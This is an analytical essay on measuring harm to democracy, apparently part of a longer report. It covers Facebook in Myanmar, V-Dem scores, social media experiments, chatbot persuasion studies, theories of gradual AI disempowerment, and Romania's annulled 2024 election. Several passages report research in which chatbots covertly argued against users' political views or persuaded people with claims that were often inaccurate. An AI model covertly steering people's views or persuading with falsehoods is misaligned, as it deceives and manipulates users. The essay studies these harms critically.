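In a company announcement, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Facebook product policy manager Warofka (2018) admitted that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Warofka also reported progress. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them before anyone complained, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on, not those it missed. According to an internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty quotes, the company took action against an estimated 2% of the hate speech on its platform.

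Amnesty concluded that Facebook had "substantially contributed" to the harm and owed the Rohingya a remedy. It interviewed 22 people, ten of them Rohingya, and drew on internal documents that a whistleblower disclosed in 2021, three years after BSR had finished. The company, now called Meta, told Amnesty it could not discuss the years before 2017 because of litigation. The company had long presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

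Which category fits depends on whether ranking posts counts as something the company does. Amnesty's category seems the better fit, at least for the spread of hatred, because Facebook's software chose posts and showed them to people who had not looked for them. BSR's category would be defensible if Facebook had done nothing more than delete its users' posts too slowly. Amnesty's evidence that Facebook contributed to the killings is much weaker, and Amnesty describes that contribution as indirect.

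### Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Germany

In May 2015 David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Myanmar, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could become in Myanmar what radio had been in Rwanda during the genocide. Researchers have measured the effects on violence of radio in Rwanda and of Facebook in Germany.

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared participation in the killing between villages that could receive the station and villages that could not, measuring it by how many people from each village the courts later prosecuted. Because transmitters tend to stand near towns, which differ from remote villages in many ways, the study relied on differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills, which block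 signals for reasons unrelated to politics. It attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages, so people did not have to hear the station themselves.

Amnesty cites a far larger figure from an earlier version of the study, which found that killings were 65–77% higher in villages that received the signal. The two figures are compatible because most villages had poor reception. If a sixth of villages received the station and violence there rose by 70%, the station would account for about a tenth of all the violence.

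Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021). They counted the anti-refugee posts each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. When such posts increased, attacks rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. Because the towns might have differed in ways they could not observe, the researchers also looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed. During these outages the link between posts and attacks disappeared, which is good evidence that the platform itself was involved.

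The Rwandan study shows that propaganda can draw more people into a genocide, although about 90% of participation there had other causes. Its result is hard to apply to Myanmar, where an army did most of the killing and civilians played a smaller part. The German study is about Facebook, but the attackers were private individuals in a state that opposed them. Its week-by-week design also can't detect hatred that builds up over five years. Experiments on platforms and political attitudes are even less relevant because they don't measure violence. A comparable study of Myanmar would need local records of Facebook use, but the army has bulldozed dozens of the villages.

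If Facebook accounted for even 1% of 10,000 deaths, that would be 100 people, more than the highest estimate of Medicare patients killed by six years of ransomware attacks on American hospitals. If it accounted for 10%, the Rwandan share, that would be 1,000 people.

### Which warnings existed, and who could have acted

Activists and academics warned Facebook about Myanmar every year from 2012 to 2017. Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology organisation, raised hate speech with the company's director of public policy in November 2012. In March 2015 the academic Matt Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters on posts that were getting people killed. Over lunch an employee asked whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and Schissler said it could. Madden made his comparison with Rwanda two months later.

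Some of these accounts come from the people who gave the warnings, speaking years later. A company with users in more than 150 countries must also have received many warnings that came to nothing. But even without the activists' warnings, Myanmar stood out in 2015 because it had seen mass violence against the same minority three years earlier, and a Facebook post had already helped to start a riot.

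The state, which would usually prepare for a disaster, was the main source of the danger. The only obvious way it could control the platform was to block it, which would also have cut off the activists who used Facebook to organise. The United Nations had a plan, Human Rights Up Front, to bring all its agencies together when serious abuses threatened. The UN mission found that the agencies had rarely, if ever, followed it in Myanmar, and that many had put development work and quiet diplomacy first. That left preparation to Facebook, which had no staff in the country but controlled the platform's ranking, moderation and payments to publishers.

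In 2018, Facebook adopted much of what it would have needed by 2015 to be prepared. It hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. It began to remove misinformation that might contribute to imminent violence, and to show violent and dehumanising comments to fewer people while reviewers checked them. Most of this could have been done with the technology available in 2015. Automatic detection would have been harder, partly because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard way of encoding Burmese text, so Facebook had more reason to hire reviewers.

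A plan would also have needed an emergency contact for local groups and agreed events that would trigger stricter measures. During the Mandalay riots, activists wrote to Facebook about the killings and heard nothing, but when Schissler asked about the government's block on the site, Facebook replied immediately. The trigger could have been those riots or the violence of October 2016, when ARSA's first attacks and the army's reprisals drove 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Measures that began in October 2016 would have been in place for most of the ten months before August 2017.

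If Facebook had hired more moderators and the warnings had proved wrong, it would have spent some money on salaries and wrongly deleted some posts. Those deletions would have mattered, because BSR warned that moderators might remove posts exposing abuses along with posts encouraging them, and the people it interviewed credited Facebook with a large gain in free expression. Still, better moderation might have kept some civilians from joining the violence, though it would not have stopped the army. The possible loss was so great that even a small chance of reducing it would have justified both the salaries and the mistaken deletions.

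Similar warning signs have appeared in other countries. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that hate speech is surging in the Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, after social media companies cut back their moderation. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) urges platforms not to repeat their earlier failures.

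### Courts and claims for reparation

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. Solomon (2026) writes in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* that this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for genocide. The court has no jurisdiction over companies. Solomon, who thinks Facebook owes the Rohingya justice too, writes that the judges described the platform's role at length but said little about the company's responsibility.

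Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States in December 2021 in a $150 billion class action (Courthouse News, *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*). They argued, among other things, that Facebook's recommendation algorithms were a defective product. A district judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year time limit. They had sued about three years after BSR's study came out (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*).

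In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on other grounds. Nelson (2026), in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, wrote for the court that Section 230 protected Meta. This US law shields web companies from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid Section 230 by asking the court to apply foreign law. The judges refused, but according to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, the majority did not decide whether the US constitution rules out that approach, so other plaintiffs may try it.

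A separate opinion in the case complained that courts had turned Section 230 into "an all-purpose liability shield". *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objected that the judges had raised the issue themselves and ignored the time limit, on which the lower court had decided the case. Two of the plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Neither court had examined whether Facebook contributed to the violence.

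Refugees also brought a claim in Britain in December 2021, and another group, from the camps in Bangladesh, complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. That group had originally asked Facebook for only $1 million for education, about what Meta earned in profit every 11 minutes in 2021. The company refused, saying it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities".

Money could not have undone most of the harm. BSR judged how severe a harm was by its scale, its scope and whether it could be remedied. Sawyeddollah, a 21-year-old refugee who supported the request, told Amnesty that Facebook could not give the Rohingya back their former lives. He said they would have to rebuild their lives themselves and needed schools to do so.

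## Studies that try to measure slow damage to democracy

The German study of Facebook compared one week with the next, but a democracy can weaken over a decade. Researchers have tried to measure this slow damage in three ways. Some ask experts to score every country each year, some pool the results of hundreds of studies of digital media, and some run experiments in which they change what people see online and then ask about their political views. Expert scores come closest to describing a whole political system, but they don't identify what caused a change. Experiments are much better at identifying causes, though mostly of small shifts in individual opinion over weeks or months.

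### Expert scores for whole countries

The largest set of scores comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 experts answer questions about countries they know, such as how much the government harasses journalists. Several experts usually answer each question. A statistical model combines their answers, adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, and calculates a margin of error. The project's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. It combines measures of the quality of elections, the freedoms elections depend on, checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

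Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. About 41% of the world's population lives in them. The United States' democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, a level it last had in 1965. The 2025 fall was the country's largest in one year since the data begin in 1789. Nord and colleagues attribute it mainly to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. The score for how well Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year.

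No opinion survey could have measured that change in Congress. But the scores cannot show whether social media helped to cause the decline.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the experts. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts' ratings may have fallen only because the experts became more pessimistic. More objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of such a bias, and that counting election defeats misses subtler ways of tilting a contest. Neither side had data from 2025, when the American score fell sharply.

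### A review of 496 articles

In *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues collected 496 articles and recorded whether each linked digital media use to higher or lower levels of political factors such as trust or participation.

The results were mixed. Digital media were associated with more political participation and consumption of political information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. They were more strongly linked to lower political trust, more support for populists and greater polarisation in established democracies.

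Most of the articles reported only correlations. People who already distrust their government may spend more time online, for example, which would produce the same pattern even if the internet had no effect on trust. The review also mostly compared the directions of the findings, so we can't use it to estimate how much of any country's loss of trust came from digital media. But its results make it hard to defend a single verdict on whether the internet is good or bad for democracy.

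### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics work with its own researchers on a series of large experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested ranking, the mechanism that Amnesty emphasised in Myanmar. The experiment gave a random share of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

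Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They reduced the posts that some users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including belief in false claims.

For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random subset to leave the platform for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving reduced political participation, mainly online, but had close to zero effect on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. The samples were large enough to rule out large effects on these three outcomes.

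These are strong results about individuals over a few months. However, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election to reduce the amount of unreliable news users saw. The newest-first experiment therefore partly compared that feed with a normal feed that contained less unreliable news than usual.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

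Experiments with AI chatbots have found much larger effects. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rate it again. The researchers compare them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, though messages also changed people's views. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found that AI-written text shifted Americans' views even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

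In Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that chatbots would persuade this way. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Hackenburg and Tappin's chatbots persuaded best when they packed the conversation with factual claims. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in three countries, including the US before its 2024 election, in which chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less.

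Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The humans included 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

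The participants in these studies had all agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views during everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

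| Study | Kind of persuasion | People in the comparison | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation | 76,977 in all | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of one model's effect left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation | 2,782 followed up | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | 1,406 | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |
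| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 2,566 | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured |

Velez and colleagues converted their results into votes in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation would have shifted 21% of voters, and the hidden persuasion about 1%, with a margin of error from −1.6% to 3.7%.

One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. But even people who received the argument seem to have shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using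 it.

This is the best evidence so far of what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, and it suggests that the larger figures from survey experiments are a poor guide to ordinary use. It doesn't show what a company could achieve by training a model to persuade, or by slanting its answers on many topics in the same direction for years.

### Why slow damage resists measurement

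The most obvious obstacle is that the damage can take years to appear. The ten-month follow-up in the 2026 debating experiments was unusually long for this kind of research, but hostility on Facebook in Myanmar built up for about five years before August 2017. A five-year experiment would have to keep two groups apart while the platforms, the models and the politicians all changed.

Even a long experiment would need a comparison society unaffected by the technology. The people who left Facebook in 2020 still had friends who used it, read newspapers that competed for clicks on it, and chose between politicians who campaigned on it. Suppose Facebook had made the whole country ten points more hostile over the previous decade. Those who left and those who stayed would both have brought that extra hostility into the experiment, and six weeks off Facebook might have removed almost none of it. The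 measured effect would then have been close to zero even though the true effect was large.

Experiments on opinion can also miss damage to institutions. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a government agency that asks for public comments on a proposal. Officials tend to treat a fluent, detailed letter as a sign that the writer cares about the issue. If AI writes such letters for everyone, officials may misjudge what the public wants, even though every letter is honest and comes from a real person. A study like that of Velez and colleagues would not detect this problem, because nobody's views would have changed.

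The measured decline in democracy also depends on how one averages V-Dem's country scores. If every country counts equally, democracy has fallen 10% from its peak, to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen 30%, to its 1978 level. If they are weighted by the size of their economies, it has fallen more than 36%, to its lowest level in over 50 years. All three averages are valid, but they measure different things, and converting any of them into deaths or dollars requires a further judgement, such as those experts were asked to make in a later MIT survey.

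People also disagree about what counts as damage. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues classed rising participation as probably good for democracy and falling trust as probably bad. But joining an extremist movement is also participation, and citizens who learn that their government is corrupt ought to trust it less. Better data would not resolve this disagreement, because two people could accept all the same data and still disagree about whether a country was worse off.

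Points of no return may matter most, and they are the hardest to observe. According to Nord and colleagues, countries have reversed about 70% of the democratic declines in the current global wave. Guatemala has fully recovered, while Poland is still below its 2015 level despite a change of government. Nobody can yet know whether the remaining 30% are permanent or could still be reversed.

The difference between temporary and lasting decline would have a large effect on any estimate of expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a declining country has a 70% chance of recovering after eight years and a 30% chance of not recovering within a century. The expected loss is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 100, or about 36 years of democracy. The case without recovery accounts for 30 of those years, so the estimate depends mostly on the probability that researchers know least about.

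### How small harms might add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think slow damage could end in a disaster as bad as any sudden one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the familiar scenario of a takeover by superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

The argument begins with familiar harms, including manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs. This is its best-supported premise, although the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that hidden persuasion is weaker than many people assumed.

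Kasirzadeh then argues that such harms worsen one another. For example, surveillance might provoke resistance, which governments would answer with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. This is plausible, but cascades can also stop. Losses from the NotPetya cyberattack apparently spread no further than its victims' direct customers.

The next premise is that societies lose resilience faster than they rebuild it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within a downward trend. V-Dem's figures offer some support, since 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and only 18 were becoming more democratic. But the 70% reversal rate suggests that many political systems recover reasonably well.

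Kasirzadeh argues that after enough erosion, society crosses a threshold beyond which even a modest shock sets off cascading failure, and compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The comparison shows how individually minor contributions can add up, but climate scientists can measure how much carbon dioxide is in the air, whereas nobody has a similar measure of accumulated damage to institutions. Kasirzadeh suggests that expert judgement, historical precedent and continuous monitoring could help set thresholds, but leaves that task to other work.

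Finally, the argument requires the collapse to be permanent. Otherwise, it describes a terrible period of history but not an existential catastrophe. This premise has the least evidence. Kasirzadeh illustrates the sequence with an imagined world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario helps show how the steps could connect, but it gives no reason to think they will.

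With five premises, the conclusion is very sensitive to how confident one is in each. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 50% each it is about 3%.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similarly grave conclusion, but its scenario involves no final shock. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, competition pushes firms and states to use it even if they would prefer not to. They then have less reason to respond to what people want.

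People might try to use votes and laws to compensate, but the paper argues that losses in one area weaken the defences in others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence lawmakers, while AI-made culture changes what voters ask for. If this went far enough, people could lose any practical means of regaining control, even though no AI system had seized it.

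The premise about incentives is partly persuasive. A government that relies on taxes from millions of workers has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. But pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies without doing paid work, so votes and legal rights clearly matter on their own to some degree. A defender could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. No modern society has stopped depending on people's work, so historical evidence can't settle the question.

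Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a more limited claim. They describe seven ways in which AI could weaken the links between what citizens tell institutions, what institutions decide, and how citizens hold them to account. They think all seven are already visible to some degree. In one, AI-written submissions overwhelm an agency. In another, plausible falsehoods become far easier to produce than to check. In a third, governments buy AI systems and thereby let the developers' values influence public decisions. Because these mechanisms concern particular institutions, researchers can test them much more easily than a theory of civilisational collapse, although finding one at work would not show that an institution has failed.

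### The case that the fears outrun the evidence

Before the many elections of 2024, European Commission vice-president Věra Jourová compared AI-generated fakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* contrasts her warning with research by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

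After reviewing the evidence from 2024, Simon and Altay (2025) similarly concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. There were still incidents, such as the automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice days before the New Hampshire primary and told an estimated 25,000 voters to save their vote for November. But documenting a deception like this does not show that it changed a result.

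Misinformation in general may also reach fewer people than the public debate implies. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on what people see online and found that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that a small group who already want such content accounts for most of it. Political conversations with chatbots may also be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Requests for advice on whom to vote for made up about 0.01%.

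The sceptics have strong evidence about the elections of 2024. That evidence is less reassuring about later elections, since the chatbots that beat elite debaters in 2026 included newer models, and it is also incomplete. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* describes researchers who had to build their own archive of AI-made political material. They wanted to replace speculation with evidence, partly in response to stories about deepfakes that they considered overblown.

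More importantly, the sceptics mostly address whether AI changed votes, while Kulveit and Kasirzadeh write about what happens to institutions over many years, so a finding that AI changed no election result would not refute either of them. But this also makes their theories hard to disprove. If a calm election is treated as only a temporary recovery, and a troubled one as erosion, then no election could be evidence against the theory. Anyone who wants governments to act on such a theory should be able to name, in advance, an observation that would make it less likely.

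Acting on exaggerated fears can also do harm. A government that treats every false post as a threat to democracy may restrict legitimate speech, which V-Dem's experts would correctly record as damage.

### What an early indicator would need

V-Dem already publishes something close to an early warning. It treats a country as being in democratic decline once its score on an index of electoral democracy has fallen by 0.1, and puts it on a Watchlist once the score has fallen by at least three-quarters of that amount. The 2026 list names eight countries, including Portugal and Bulgaria. Five of the eight had been listed before without yet reaching the 0.1 threshold, so being listed does not mean that a decline will soon follow. To use the list properly, a government would need to know how many listed countries go on to decline, and how many declines begin in countries that were not listed beforehand.

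Yearly indexes are also slow. The American score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by only about 0.04 in 2024 before it dropped by 0.18 in 2025. V-Dem published the 2025 figures in March 2026, and the American score still relied partly on the 2024 vote, because experts reassess the quality of elections only in election years. A yearly index can show long trends, but it would have been far too slow to help the Romanian court that had to decide within days in 2024 whether to annul an election.

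A better indicator would measure something that changes before an institution fails and that officials can count often. For AI-written comments, officials might track the number of submissions per official, the time an agency takes to answer them, and the share of people who confirm in a follow-up call that the comment reflects their view. For chatbots, Velez and colleagues suggest measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They also recommend independent audits that repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check for a political shift in its answers. A hidden instruction can persuade people only by changing what the chatbot writes, so an outsider has a fair chance of detecting it.

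These measures need a fixed baseline from before the damage. V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, which improves past scores but can also change them after a government has acted on them. An indicator meant to trigger a response should include the original figures alongside the revised ones.

A measure of slow damage to democracy should report its components separately. If an audit found that a popular chatbot had begun to favour one party, a single democracy score might hardly move and would not show a regulator which company to investigate, whereas a separate measure of chatbot bias would. The regulator could decide beforehand how large a shift should start an inquiry, based on how often the audit raised false alarms when run on unaltered chatbots.

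## Romania's annulled election of 2024 and the question of when to declare an emergency

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a covert TikTok campaign had spoiled a presidential election, with no criteria agreed in advance for making that decision. It annulled the vote two days before the run-off. Canada has had a written procedure for warning voters about interference since 2019, and it has not issued a formal warning under that procedure in three general elections.

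### From the first round to the rerun

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few people had taken seriously, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a pro-EU candidate, took 19.2% and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, 19.1%, according to Neural Times. Only the top two advance to a run-off, and Ciolacu missed it by fewer than 3,000 votes.

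Four days later Romania's defence council reviewed intelligence about the campaign but did not publish it. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence on 4 December and prosecutors opened an investigation the same day. The court then took up the case on its own initiative and on 6 December unanimously annulled the entire election. Romanians abroad were already queuing to vote in the run-off, according to Verfassungsblog's *Shooting Democracy in the Foot?* (2024).

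On 11 March 2025 the court also rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun. Andreescu (2025) criticises both this ruling and the annulment in *The presidential elections of 2024/2025*. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May with about 54% of the vote against the nationalist George Simion.

The Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online* called Romania the first country to overturn a result over alleged foreign meddling through social media. ACTMedia's *Constitutional Court's head* (2026) reports that Simina Tănăsescu, the president of Romania's Constitutional Court, argues that the ruling was not an isolated case in Europe. Both claims can be true, since Austria's constitutional court also annulled a presidential run-off, in 2016, but over officials' handling of postal votes.

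### What the court knew

Charter 97 (2024) reported that the intelligence services thought 25,000 TikTok accounts might have campaigned for Georgescu. The Polish research centre OSW (2024) summarised the services' other main claims. They said the campaign's reach and coordination suggested a "state actor", and hinted that this was Russia. They also described large cyberattacks on election authorities, allegedly by Russian hackers, and reported that Bogdan Peșchir, the owner of an IT company, had spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending and denied any connection with Russia.

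The claim about money was the easiest to check, because payments leave records. Investigators can also detect coordinated accounts, but finding them doesn't show who controls them. The services seem to have inferred a state's involvement largely from the scale of the operation. They published no measurement of how many votes the campaign won.

Georgescu finished 3.8 points ahead of Ciolacu, so the campaign would have decided who reached the run-off if it brought in about a sixth of Georgescu's votes, or fewer if some of those voters would otherwise have chosen Ciolacu. It is plausible that the campaign had this much effect, because Georgescu had been so obscure. But many voters may have liked what they saw, and their support is no less real if the promotion was secretly paid for.

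The court cited "multiple irregularities", including breaches of campaign finance rules and unequal opportunities for the candidates, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024). It did not formally rely on proof that Russia was responsible.

### What has come out since

Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence" of Russian interference. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had found that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival of Georgescu, had funded a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting him. The party denied that it had meant to help him.

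In 2025 Dan promised a full report on the annulment. In August 2026 the presidency widened the report's scope to two decades of Russian hybrid operations (Popescu and Vochin, 2026, *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*). On 27 November Dan said that the court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending and not over Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). Later that day he added that this did not mean Russia had made no attempt to interfere (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). On 3 December he said that Georgescu had had connections with Russia and that the coming report would detail them (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

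Dan's position is coherent, since a court can object to hidden money no matter who supplied it. But the Russian connections will remain an assertion until the report comes out. Dan is also president only because the court ordered a new election.

The criminal cases may not settle whether the annulment was justified either. On 6 August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin, according to *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (Dumitrescu, 2026). The charges concern an alleged plot after the annulment, so convictions would not show that the annulment was right. Prosecutors have also opened a file on the annulment itself after 600 complaints, according to *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026).

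### Did the annulment do more harm than the interference?

Supporters of the annulment can point out that fining Georgescu later would not have given eliminated candidates another chance. Waiting for a full investigation would also have meant holding the run-off first, and undoing an election is much harder once the winner is in office.

Opponents reply that the court threw out every vote, including those of more than 2 million people who had chosen Georgescu. It did so four days after confirming the result, relying largely on intelligence notes that nobody had tested in a hearing. Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR called the annulment a judicial coup, while Ciolacu supported it, according to PISM (2024), a Polish institute. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, told Novacovici and Hera (2026), in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, that the annulment remains a black stain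 on the court's history.

Another objection to the annulment is its timing, since voters had been able to read the intelligence since 4 December and could have taken it into account at the run-off. This is a good argument if the concern was that voters did not know who was promoting Georgescu. It is weaker if the campaign had already kept out a candidate who would otherwise have qualified for the run-off, because a vote between Georgescu and Lasconi could not have corrected that.

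The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, held in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that courts must have the power to annul elections, since nobody can rule out fraud, but should use it only in very exceptional circumstances. It warned that annulments could create mistrust and reduce turnout at repeat elections, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). Its test was whether something had "irremediably affected" the integrity of the election, and whether annulling would do less harm than accepting a flawed outcome (Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*). The commission did not rule on the Romanian decision itself, though the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, in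 *Venice Commission*, read the report as showing that the annulment had violated several democratic standards.

The feared fall in turnout did not happen. About 53% of voters took part in both first rounds, and nearly 65% voted in the run-off of May 2025. The effect on trust is harder to assess. The Economist Intelligence Unit lowered Romania's democracy score for 2024 to 5.99, just low enough to move the country from "flawed democracy" to "hybrid regime", and gave the cancelled election as a reason. But a single score can't show how much of the harm came from the annulment and how much from the campaign.

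The decision to annul is easier to defend than the way the court reached it. Hidden spending on that scale was a serious breach, but the court could have heard the evidence in public and explained why it thought the breach had changed the result. Excluding Georgescu from the rerun made it harder to persuade his supporters that the annulment was meant to ensure a fair contest.

### Canada's panel of senior officials

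The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* made five senior civil servants responsible for deciding whether to warn voters. They were the Clerk of the Privy Council (who heads the civil service), the national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. The protocol applied only from the start of the campaign until the result was clear or a new government took office. The panel had no power to cancel a vote.

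To issue a warning, the panel had to reach a consensus that one incident, or several together, threatened "Canada's ability to have a free and fair election". Its members weighed how far the incident undermined that ability, whether it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials were in the intelligence. They did not have to establish who was responsible, because ministers recognised that there might not be time to do so. CFJC Today's *Federal announcement about a threat to coming election* quoted an official's explanation in 2019 that the threshold was high because 20 or 30 interventions would themselves disrupt an election.

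In 2019 the panel learned that suspected Chinese agents in Canada might have received money from China, but it found the purpose too unclear to justify a warning. In 2021 Chinese-language outlets spread inaccurate stories about the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, and about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative MP who had proposed a register of foreign influence. The panel again issued no warning, because security agencies could not distinguish the stories from ordinary political debate and the panel thought the media had largely corrected them.

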